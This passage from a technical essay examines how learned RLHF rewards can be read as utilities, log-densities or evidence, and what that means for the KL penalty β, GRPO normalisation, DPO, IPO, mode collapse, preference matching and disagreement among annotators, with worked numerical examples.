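and the factor of 2 in front doesn't affect which policy is best. The optimum therefore depends only on the ratio of the rewards to β. A defender of the utility reading can accept the doubled rewards and double β to match. As a description of the annotators, though, the doubled rewards are false, since the predicted shares no longer match their choices.

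Rewards can also double without anyone rescaling them. Sun and colleagues model an annotator's chance of choosing the better answer as σ(b × gap), where b is the annotator's ability. If a developer hires a new team with the same values and twice the ability, the team will choose A over B in 90% of comparisons, and the learned rewards will be twice as large. At β = 1, the trained policy will then give A 89% of the time instead of 69%.

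Under the utility reading, the larger change is a side effect of better measurement, and the developer should cancel it by doubling β. Under the evidence reading, the change is reasonable, because more reliable evidence justifies a larger update. The developer can't tell from the comparisons alone that ability was the cause, because ability appears only as a multiplier on the gap, like Xing's m.

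### What β measures

If r is a utility, β is how much reward the developer will give up to avoid one unit of KL divergence. In the example, moving from the uniform reference policy to the policy with 69% A adds 0.676 to expected reward and 0.308 to the divergence, or about 2.2 in reward per unit of divergence. Going on to always give A adds another 0.422 to expected reward and 0.791 to the divergence, or about 0.53 per unit. At β = 1, only the first change raises expected reward by more than it raises the KL penalty. If developers measured utility in dollars, β would be in dollars per unit of divergence, and they would have to multiply it by 100 if they switched to cents.

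The exchange rate also governs how easily rewards can overcome the reference policy's habits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the optimal policy in terms of log-odds:

log [π_opt(y) / π_opt(y′)] = log [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)] / β

Each increase of β in the reward gap therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by e, about 2.7. With the reference policy that gives A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, the optimal policy at β = 2 gives them 21%, 37% and 42% of the time. It gives C twice as often as A, although annotators chose A over C in 90% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues show that the optimal policy favors the worse answer whenever the reference policy's log-odds against the better one exceed the reward gap divided by β. This is the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence, so they don't regard it as a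 failure of RLHF.

Under the evidence reading, the likelihood is raised to the power 1/β. Halving β therefore counts the evidence twice. Setting β = 2 takes the square root of the likelihoods, which turns 9, 3 and 1 into 3, 1.73 and 1 and gives each comparison half its usual weight. That could make sense if many of the comparisons repeat the same annotator's bias and so aren't independent evidence. The result above then reflects a prior for C strong enough to outweigh the discounted evidence.

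The density reading leaves the least choice of β. With a uniform reference policy, only β = 1 reproduces the implicit preference distribution. A smaller β makes the policy more concentrated than that distribution, and a larger β makes it less concentrated.

### The scale of a single prompt

Scale matters most when one model must divide its limited capacity among many prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a unit conversion, and 95% of annotators choose the correct answer over a wrong one. Another asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The unsafe answer reads well and its error is easy to miss, so only 60% choose the safe answer. The reward gap is 2.944 for the unit conversion and 0.405 for the medicine question.

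If a model can learn to answer only one of these prompts well, improving its answer to the unit conversion raises expected reward about seven times as much as improving its answer to the question about medicines. Suppose the developer then gives the medicines comparison to pharmacists, and 97% of them choose the safe answer. The reward gap for that comparison rises to 3.476, so improving the medicines answer now raises expected reward more, although neither the answers nor the danger to the patient has changed.

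Under Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, a cardinal utility can be rescaled only by the same factor for all prompts. But if the spread of the annotators' noise varies between prompts, the learned reward in effect scales the utility for each prompt by its own factor.

The same dependence affects a policy with no limit on its capacity. At β = 1, with a reference policy that gives the two answers to each prompt equally often, the KL-regularised policy gives the correct conversion 95% of the time and the safe medical answer 60% of the time, which are exactly the annotators' percentages. This is the intended result under the density reading. Under the evidence reading, the policy moved only a little because annotators who could barely tell the answers apart supplied weak evidence. But a developer who reads r as a utility has trained a model that gives unsafe advice 40% of the time, because the reward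 penalises the danger only slightly.

### Dividing by the spread

Some training methods remove the scale of each prompt altogether. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes an "advantage" for each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

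Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Subtracting the mean reward only removes a constant for the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it removes the scale of the rewards. If a group contains A, B and C once each, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. They would be the same if the rewards were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.

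If r is a utility, the division discards information about how much the choice of answer matters for that prompt. If r is a log-likelihood, it discards information about how strongly the annotators' choices favour one answer.

Suppose the developer measures the standard deviation for the two prompts above once, under the reference policy. The gap between the better and worse answers becomes 2 on both prompts, and at β = 1 the optimal policy gives the better answer 88% of the time on each. In GRPO, the standard deviation changes as the policy does, so the final figures would differ. The annotators' inconsistency no longer makes the policy less likely to give the better answer to the medical question, but a prompt whose answers differ only in a comma would get the same 88%. Giving every prompt equal weight is itself a judgement about value, and no comparison supports it.

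*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examines division by the standard deviation in a setting where rewards come from a rule rather than annotators. A correct answer to a mathematics question scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. When a model answers a question correctly half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5. At 99% it is about 0.1, so dividing by it raises that question's weight relative to the first about fivefold. Very hard questions gain weight in the same way. The paper calls this a "difficulty bias" and contrasts it with the more common practice of normalising across a whole batch of prompts. That practice multiplies all the batch's rewards by the same factor, which preserves the trade-offs between its prompts.

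The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, omits GRPO's divisions by the standard deviation and by the length of each answer. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, GRPO kept producing longer answers even after its reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. Since Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once and the main effects are on length, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone. The claim that dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights of prompts follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the experiment.

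### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a requirement they call order consistency. They consider this enough for methods that sample answers and select among them, and for problems in which the policy can choose the best answer to each prompt separately.

They are right about best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. With a uniform reference policy, best-of-2 returns A 56% of the time, B 33% and C 11%. For best-of-4, the figures are 80%, 19% and 1%. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would give the same results. The number of draws, n, determines how far the output departs from the reference policy, so no β is needed and the unit of reward has no effect.

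If only order matters, developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues instead train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, given only the prompt and that answer. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. The classifiers usually selected better answers, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

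All these tests used best-of-500 selection. Sun and colleagues explain that training a separate policy with PPO for each run would have taken too much compute. The results therefore support order consistency for best-of-500 selection, where it is already mathematically shown to be sufficient, but do not test it for policy training.

Ranking the answers to each prompt isn't enough when a developer compares policies by expected reward across prompts. Suppose the better and worse answers to one prompt have utilities of 10 and 4, and those to another have utilities of 5 and 0. One policy answers the first prompt well and the second badly, and another does the reverse.

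| | True utilities | Learned rewards in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, better and worse answers | 10 and 4 | 10 and 8 |
| Second prompt, better and worse answers | 5 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| Total for the model that is good on the first prompt | 10 | 10 |
| Total for the model that is good on the second prompt | 9 | 17 |

The learned rewards put all four answers in the correct order but favour the wrong model. Rewards can also order the answers to a single prompt correctly and still give the wrong comparison between gambles on them. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 for A, B and C make an even chance of A or C worth 50, compared with 1 for a certain B, whereas the original rewards make the two options equal. Size also matters under the KL penalty, because the optimal policy depends on each reward gap divided by β.

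In another respect, order consistency is too strict. Sun and colleagues require the correct order even between answers to different prompts, but adding a constant to all of one prompt's rewards can change that order without changing any policy. They also recommend asking annotators to compare answers across prompts, which improved best-of-500 selection in their experiments. The improvement was largest when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality, which suggests that it came from more varied pairs. Learning how rewards compare across prompts can't have helped directly, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

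### When every annotator agrees

The reward gap between two answers has no upper limit. If every annotator chooses the same answer, the loss for the pair is −log σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's reward minus the other's. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward gap between two answers is infinite, the optimal policy never gives the losing answer, whatever the strength β of the KL penalty, because dividing an infinite gap by β leaves it infinite. As annotators approach agreement, even a large penalty has less and less effect.

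Unanimous preferences may be rare among annotators, but small samples often look unanimous. If 80% of annotators would choose the better answer, three chosen at random have a 51% chance of all choosing it. Preference datasets typically include each pair only once, so the observed percentage for each pair is either 0% or 100%.

Standard RLHF has some protection because developers limit how closely the reward model fits the data, so its rewards never become infinite. Azar and colleagues think this accidental underfitting is crucial to keeping the policy near the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. In one of their simulations, DPO learned from three answers, with one comparison for each pair and a clear winner. It converged to always giving the winner at every β they tried. The probability of an answer that has only lost goes to zero, even after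 a single loss, which is very little evidence against it.

Yang and colleagues cite findings by Fisch and others that, with language models, DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even preferred answers with almost no probability. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so both answers can become less likely while the ratio grows. The lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset.

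An infinite gap makes little sense as a difference in utility. If A were infinitely better than C, and B only somewhat better than C, then any chance of A, however small, with C otherwise, would be preferable to B for certain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom rules this out. As a log-likelihood, an infinite gap is coherent but implies certainty, which a few comparisons can't justify. The natural correction under that reading is to treat the true percentage as uncertain. If every percentage is equally likely beforehand, three wins out of three give an estimate of 80% and a gap of 1.386.

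### From log-odds to win rates

Azar and colleagues change the reward itself. They start from a general objective:

maximise over π: the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ of rival answers, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ converts a probability p into its log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average of Ψ over the rivals to an answer y is r(y) minus the rivals' mean reward. That mean is a constant, so the objective has the same solution as standard RLHF.

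Written this way, the objective makes the effect of log-odds easy to see. Raising an answer's win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3 to its reward, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues propose using the probability itself, Ψ(p) = p, and call the resulting method identity preference optimisation (IPO). An answer's reward is now its win rate against the rivals, which always lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is

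π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(win rate of y / β)

so the penalty keeps its force. Suppose there are two answers, annotators always choose the first, and the reference policy and μ are both uniform. Counting a comparison with an identical answer as half a win, the win rates are 75% and 25%. IPO gives the first answer 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% of the time in all three cases.

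Like DPO, IPO can learn directly from recorded comparisons. For each one, it minimises

(log [π(y_w) π_ref(y_l) / (π(y_l) π_ref(y_w))] − 1/(2β))²

The logarithm measures how far the policy has moved towards the winner, and its target is finite, 1/(2β). When the comparison goes the other way, the target is −1/(2β). If one answer beats its only rival 75% of the time, the targets average 0.25/β, which is the difference between the two win rates divided by 2β.

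If rivals are drawn uniformly from A, B and C, the three answers have win rates of 72%, 50% and 28%. With a uniform reference policy, IPO at β = 0.2 produces A, B and C 69%, 23% and 8% of the time. Standard RLHF at β = 1 gives the same percentages after rounding. When preferences are this mild, changing β can achieve nearly the same effect as changing Ψ. The methods differ mainly when annotators are nearly unanimous. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a handful of possible answers and left language models to later work.

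The utility reading motivates this remedy. IPO still maximises an expected value subject to a penalty, but replaces the learned reward with a value that can't become infinite. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as the usual KL-regularised objective with a different reward. Win rates even avoid the premise about gambles, because a policy's chance of beating a random rival is exactly the average of its answers' chances. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, so it can handle cyclic preferences, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. Under a log-likelihood reading, an answer with no chance of winning should have a likelihood of zero, but IPO never reduces its odds against another answer by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

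A win rate still doesn't measure how much an answer matters. If the rivals for each question are the same two answers in equal numbers, the difference in win rate is 0.45 for the unit conversion and 0.10 for the question about medicines. The conversion still takes priority, by 4.5 to one instead of seven to one, because annotators judged it more consistently.

The sizes of the new rewards also depend on the rivals. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats IPO's optimal policy as a function of the preferences, the reference policy and the distribution from which answers are sampled for comparison. With uniform rivals, B's win rate is halfway between those of A and C. If 80% of the rivals are C and the rest are split between A and B, the gap between A and B is 0.17 and the gap between B and C is 0.24. If 80% are A and the rest are split between B and C, the gap between A and B is 0.24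 and the gap between B and C is 0.17. But under the Bradley–Terry model, changing the rivals only adds the same constant to every answer's log-odds reward.

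## Which policy is best under each reading

The best policy is the reward-maximising policy under the utility reading, the implicit preference distribution p* under the density reading, and the posterior under the evidence reading. The table compares the three at β = 1 for the reference policy that gives A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from p* | KL from posterior |
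|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.197 | 0.368 | 0.981 |
| Sampling from exp(r) | 69% | 23% | 8% | 1.775 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Posterior | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 1.236 | 0.247 | 0 |

Each of the three policies is best by a different standard, so we can't tell from the scores alone which target is right. With a uniform reference policy, the last two rows would be the same.

### Why a maximiser gains nothing by randomising

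Expected reward is an average of the answers' rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest reward. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A adds 0.022 to the expected reward, and moving one from B to A adds 0.011. Expected reward is therefore highest when A has all the probability. If two answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them has the same expected reward as either one alone, so randomising between them is optimal but no better than always choosing one.

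Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with a nearly even split. If 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the first answer's reward is only 0.04 higher, yet the reward-maximising policy gives it every time. Giving the answers 51% and 49% of the time would lower the expected reward by about 0.02, and nothing in the maximiser's objective would offset even that small loss.

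The exact sizes of the utilities don't affect this result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves a related point, that if the reward correctly measures how acceptable each answer is, the KL-regularised policy is at least as likely as the reference policy to reach any given standard of quality. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. In the example, the reference policy gives B or better 40% of the time, the posterior 75%, sampling from exp(r) 92%, and always giving A 100%. The chance of getting A rises in the same order. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C, and who judges policies by expected utility, therefore ranks the four policies in that order, from worst to best.

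If r is a trustworthy utility, the posterior is better than the reference policy but much worse than always giving A. Someone who reads r as a utility therefore needs another reason to choose the posterior over always giving A, such as doubts about the reward model.

### The likeliest answer and a typical one

If r is a log-density, maximising it finds the mode of the distribution, meaning its most probable outcome. The mode can be very unlike a typical sample. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and p* is the distribution over sequences of 100 tosses. The most probable sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails.

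But all heads has a probability of only 7 × 10^−23, so it almost never occurs. There are about 10^28 different sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they account for 8% of the probability. About 97% of samples contain between 50 and 70 heads.

A policy that maximises its expected log-likelihood under p* would still produce all heads every time. Its score would be −51.1, compared with −67.3 for a policy that imitates the coin perfectly. The score is missing a term for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

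H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

A policy that always gives the same output has zero entropy, while a perfect imitation of the coin has an entropy of 67.3. Adding the entropy to the expected log-likelihood gives −KL(π ‖ p*), which is −51.1 for all heads and zero for the imitation. The objective therefore needs both terms for the best policy to be the one that matches the distribution.

The fact that the highest-reward output is untypical counts against maximisation only if the reward is a log-density. If the reward is a utility, the output is chosen for its value, and being untypical is no reason to reject it. Someone who wins a prize for every head in a series of coin flips wants all heads, however rare that result is.

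Something like the coin's behaviour occurs in text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* cites findings that a language model's most likely output is often poor, and that methods which use the whole distribution do better. One of these, minimum Bayes risk decoding for translation, samples many translations and picks the one that agrees best with the others on average. Another, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Both methods support treating a language model's log-probability as something other than a utility, but they don't support sampling as the final step, because each ends by choosing one output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding is a form of expected-utility maximisation in which the model's distribution provides the probabilities and the measure of agreement is the utility.

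### Is one answer wrong even if it is the best?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that a language model should not collapse onto one answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and that answer is the best. They blame the reward-maximisation objective, which ignores the model's distribution over answers and penalises any probability on those that score below the best. Better exploration wouldn't help, since a learner that tried every possible text would reach the same optimum.

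As evidence of harm, they list studies in which reward maximisation made text less fluent, less diverse or more repetitive, in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue, story generation and writing code. These studies show that collapse happens, but don't test the claim about a perfect reward. A reward that captured people's preferences would not rank clumsy or repetitive text first, so much of the damage must come from flaws in the rewards.

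They also concede that one could argue that only the single best output matters for tasks such as translation or summarisation. They reply that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, which helps in high-stakes uses. That is a reason to keep the distribution available for inspection, but a system could do so and still show its user only the best answer.

The claim is more convincing for a request such as "write me a story". If a million people ask for one, a million copies of the best story would be a poor result. This is consistent with the utility reading, because variety can itself have utility. But that utility belongs to the collection of stories, so no reward r(x, y) for a single answer can express it. The argument against randomising depends on an answer's value staying the same however often the policy gives it, and here the value falls with repetition.

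An example with repeated attempts shows how varied the best policy would be under such a utility. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates. Suppose that exactly one method works, that it is synthetic geometry with probability 60% and coordinates with probability 40%, and that an attempt using the right method always succeeds.

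| Independent attempts | Always synthetic | Synthetic 60% of the time | Best share for synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% solved | 52% solved | 100% |
| 2 | 60% solved | 76% solved | 60% |
| 10 | 60% solved | 99.8% solved | 51% |

With one attempt, randomising lowers the chance of success. With two, the best policy matches the percentages exactly, and with ten it is close to an even split. The best amount of variety depends on how people will use the answers, and exp(r) gives that amount only by coincidence. A system that could coordinate its attempts would do even better by trying each method once.

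Training on single answers can make this kind of performance worse. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising average reward can put much of a policy's probability on single outputs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that training on rewards a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. This is an improvement for someone who wants one answer, but a loss for someone who can check many answers and keep a correct one.

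### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to reproduce the annotators' percentages. They call a policy preference-matching if it samples in proportion to exp(r), which is also the target of the density reading. They then look for a function R that makes this policy the solution to

maximise over π: Σ π(y) [r(y) + R(π(y))]

where the probabilities π(y) sum to one.

At the maximum, a small change in any answer's probability must have the same effect on the objective as a small change in any other's. This means that

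r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

where π is short for π(y). For the preference-matching policy, r(y) equals log π plus a constant, so

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The last two terms have no effect on the best policy. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and so does C₂/π, which adds C₂ for each possible answer once it is multiplied by π and summed. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. Preference matching therefore requires maximising expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy. In the running example, always giving A scores 2.197 under this objective, and sampling in the ratio 9:3:1 scores 2.565.

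The KL penalty in standard RLHF also contains the entropy, along with a second term:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The second term rewards answers to which the reference policy assigns high probability. Xiao and colleagues call its effect an algorithmic bias because it persists even when the reward describes the annotators perfectly. Suppose the reference policy gives the answer with 51% support 10% of the time and gives the other answer 90% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 10.4% of the time. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same general type doesn't remove the bias.

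When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B, the reference policy usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preference between them was much weaker. They suspect that the gap in the reference policy's probabilities comes from differences in length. If so, an answer's much lower probability doesn't show that the reference policy gives little probability to the point of view it expresses, since that view may have a large total probability spread over many wordings.

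The reference policy's influence is a bias under the density reading, because it distorts the annotators' distribution. Under the evidence reading, the reference policy is a prior, so it is supposed to affect the result.

Preference matching also needs a reference policy in practice. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with the entropy term alone, it stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model gives each of them a small share of the probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference policy is above a threshold, and use the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

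They tested the revised method by sampling two answers to each test prompt and comparing the policy's relative probabilities for the pair with the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B, the average KL divergence between the two was 2.23 for standard RLHF and 1.57 for preference matching. On OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 for standard RLHF and 0.68 for preference matching.

These are clear improvements, but the policies are still far from matching the reward model. A policy that put all its probability on one answer of a pair, when the reward model assigned that answer only 21%, would score 1.57. The entropy of the Llama-2-7B outputs, the paper's measure of variety, also fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and their average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. The experiment shows that training can bring pairwise ratios closer to the reward model's, but it provides no evidence that people get a wider range of answers as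 a result.

### How a KL penalty can still allow collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-regularised optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. If β is 0.001, which they describe as a common value, the better answer becomes about 10^43 times as probable as the other. The worse answer keeps some probability, as the proof requires, but too little to be sampled in practice.

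When two answers have equal rewards, as all correct answers to a mathematics question do, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between their probabilities. Training therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one, and reducing the penalty doesn't change this.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which it had produced more often before training.

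The formula predicts that the original ratio should survive, so it doesn't fully explain this result. Unless the starting model almost never produced 2, training itself must have added to the collapse. *MaD-RL* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two runs rewarded only for correctness each concentrated on a single category of answer, with a different category in each run. Under the utility reading, neither outcome is a mistake. All mixtures of equally good answers earn the same average reward, so chance can determine which one the policy learns.

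Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues also attribute the loss of diversity to how training approaches its target. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ target), which imposes little penalty on a policy that covers only part of the target. Kruszewski and colleagues start from a distribution that removes incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, which is the posterior after learning that the answer is correct. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can reach the same target by minimising the divergence in either direction, so the shape of the target matters more. Each explanation seems right for different cases. The target is itself concentrated when β is small and the rewards differ, but when the rewards are equal it can be diverse and training may still fail to cover it.

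GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the target. They choose a threshold for a good answer and, among the answers that pass it, find the one that the reference policy gives most often, called z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

In the formula for the optimal policy, π_ref(y) cancels, so all good answers become equally probable. In the running example at β = 0.5, with A and B counted as good, the policy gives A and B 45% each and C 10%. The ordinary optimum gives A 71%, B 24% and C 5%.

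With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, two versions of the method averaged 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.9 for the same algorithm without the change and 4.0 for the untrained model. They also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. On a measure of diversity based on differences in meaning, they showed no such gain, and all the trained models scored below the untrained one.

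The new target doesn't follow from any of the three readings. It treats all answers above the threshold as equally valuable and spreads probability evenly over them, which requires a preference for variety that the rewards don't contain. It also gives each exact text the same probability, so an idea that can be worded in more ways still gets a larger share of the probability.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes making an outcome's probability proportional to its reward, by dividing the reward by that probability during training. This makes sense when zero has a fixed meaning, as in a reward that counts correct answers, but it doesn't suit rewards learned from comparisons. With rewards of 2.197, 1.099 and 0 for A, B and C, the policy would give A 67% of the time, B 33% and C never. Adding 5 to each reward would change the shares to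 39%, 33% and 27%, even though every predicted comparison would stay the same.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference policy

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to the expected reward and says the penalty only counteracts that reward. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The policy collapses completely if there is no penalty. When there is one, the single coefficient β controls both the entropy and the pull toward the reference policy, so a developer can't increase the entropy without also increasing the pull.

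Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 raises the annotators' odds of preferring one over the other to the tenth power. When 80% of annotators prefer one answer, the optimal policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

Their method, Soft Preference Learning, uses separate weights:

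maximise over π: expected reward + α H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The solution is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α). Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF. Setting α to 1 with a small β gives something close to preference matching, while the reference policy still suppresses gibberish. For the reference policy that favours C, setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 produces a policy that gives A 66% of the time, B 25% and C 9%. With α and β both at 0.1, the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

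Slocum and colleagues drew up to 128 solutions to each mathematics problem and counted it as solved if any was correct. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. One would expect this pattern if utility depends on the whole set of attempts, because variety helps when the favoured method is likely to fail and someone can recognise a correct solution.

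The method also made models less overconfident on multiple-choice questions, with about the same accuracy. But the best results came from values of α between standard RLHF and full matching. Quality declined as α rose further, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that one cause could be errors in the preference data, which a policy that matches the annotators also reproduces.

### Three sources of a 51/49 split

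Whether the policy should match a split in annotators' preferences depends on what caused the split. A split of 51% to 49% could come from annotators' errors, differences in taste, or indifference between the answers, and the Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward gap, 0.04, in each case.

Suppose first that one answer is correct but annotators find it hard to tell which. Each is right 51% of the time, independently of the others. A policy that matches the annotators' answer frequencies is wrong 49% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right, so a policy that always gives the majority's answer is far more reliable than any annotator. Concentrating on one answer helps here, and Slocum and colleagues compare it to majority voting. The benefit depends on independent errors, because if most annotators share a misconception, the majority will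 be wrong. Xiao and colleagues require preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, which excludes questions like this one.

Differences in taste make a better case for matching, but matching can still please fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. Xiao and colleagues use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the answers. If 51% of users want coffee and the model knows nothing about the person asking, always suggesting coffee pleases 51% of them. Suggesting coffee 51% of the time and tea 49% of the time pleases 50.02%, because the model's random choice is independent of the user's taste. A model could do better by asking, or by suggesting both.

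The case for matching tastes therefore needs a reason other than satisfying each user. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a survey finds views on how to reduce income inequality split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If a widely used model always gives the most common view, it may reinforce that view throughout society. This harm depends on the whole distribution of answers, so avoiding it is a utility of variety, like the value of different stories. Sampling reduces the harm, but each user still sees one view. An answer that sets out all four views, with their levels of support, would inform every user and could be the same each time.

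Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain also supports reporting the split. A chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers divide 90% to 10% or 20% to 80%. It can learn this from a single answer if the model reports the percentages, but has to ask many times if the model samples a preference. *MaD-RL* can train a model towards any given distribution over categories of answer, with some loss of accuracy, but the developer still has to choose the distribution.

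When an annotator is indifferent between two answers, a model can vary between them without giving worse answers. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that an annotator likes equally. A model that always picks the same one harms no individual reader, but the effect adds up across many texts. They cite research showing that words ChatGPT favours became far more frequent in academic writing after its release.

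A few stray choices in the data can cause this. If they turn a true tie into 51% to 49%, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 uses the slightly favoured word 98% of the time, even if the reference policy uses both equally. Sampling from exp(r) would use it 51% of the time. But when one synonym is common in ordinary writing and the other is rare, sampling from exp(r) makes them about equally frequent, which would read oddly. A posterior with a larger β keeps them close to their usual proportions, because equal rewards leave the reference policy's ratio unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a defect when the rare output is a correct solution, but it is an advantage with synonyms.

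One comparison per annotator can't separate the three sources, but further questions can. If the same people see the pair again weeks later, those with real differences in taste should mostly repeat their choices, while indifferent people should often switch. People who made careless errors will also switch, but giving them more time or better information should move them towards the correct answer, while doing the same for indifferent people would leave them as divided as before.

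## When annotators disagree

Suppose annotators disagree, and asking the same people again shows that they really want different things. Standard RLHF still fits one reward to everyone's choices. That reward need not follow the group's average utility or equal the logarithm of the group's average distribution.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Take two answers, G and H. Of the annotators, 70% value G over H by 1 unit and 30% value H over G by 10 units. Each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so a member of the majority picks G with probability σ(1), or 73%, and a member of the minority almost never does. The pooled share for G is

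0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 = 0.512

and the learned reward favours G by 0.047. Mean utility favours H by 2.3, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

The earlier defence of the utility reading was that noisy choices reveal how much people care. That applies to each annotator here separately, since all have logistic noise of equal spread, but it fails for the group because a choice probability can't fall below zero. At a utility gap of 10, the minority is already almost certain to choose H. If the gap were 100, H's mean utility would be 29.3 higher than the alternative's, but the pooled share choosing H would barely change.

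Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a realistic version in which a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, though it matters a lot to the few who need it. Siththaranjan et al. use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This can include the annotator's identity, instructions or passing mood.

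### The pooled reward ranks by Borda count

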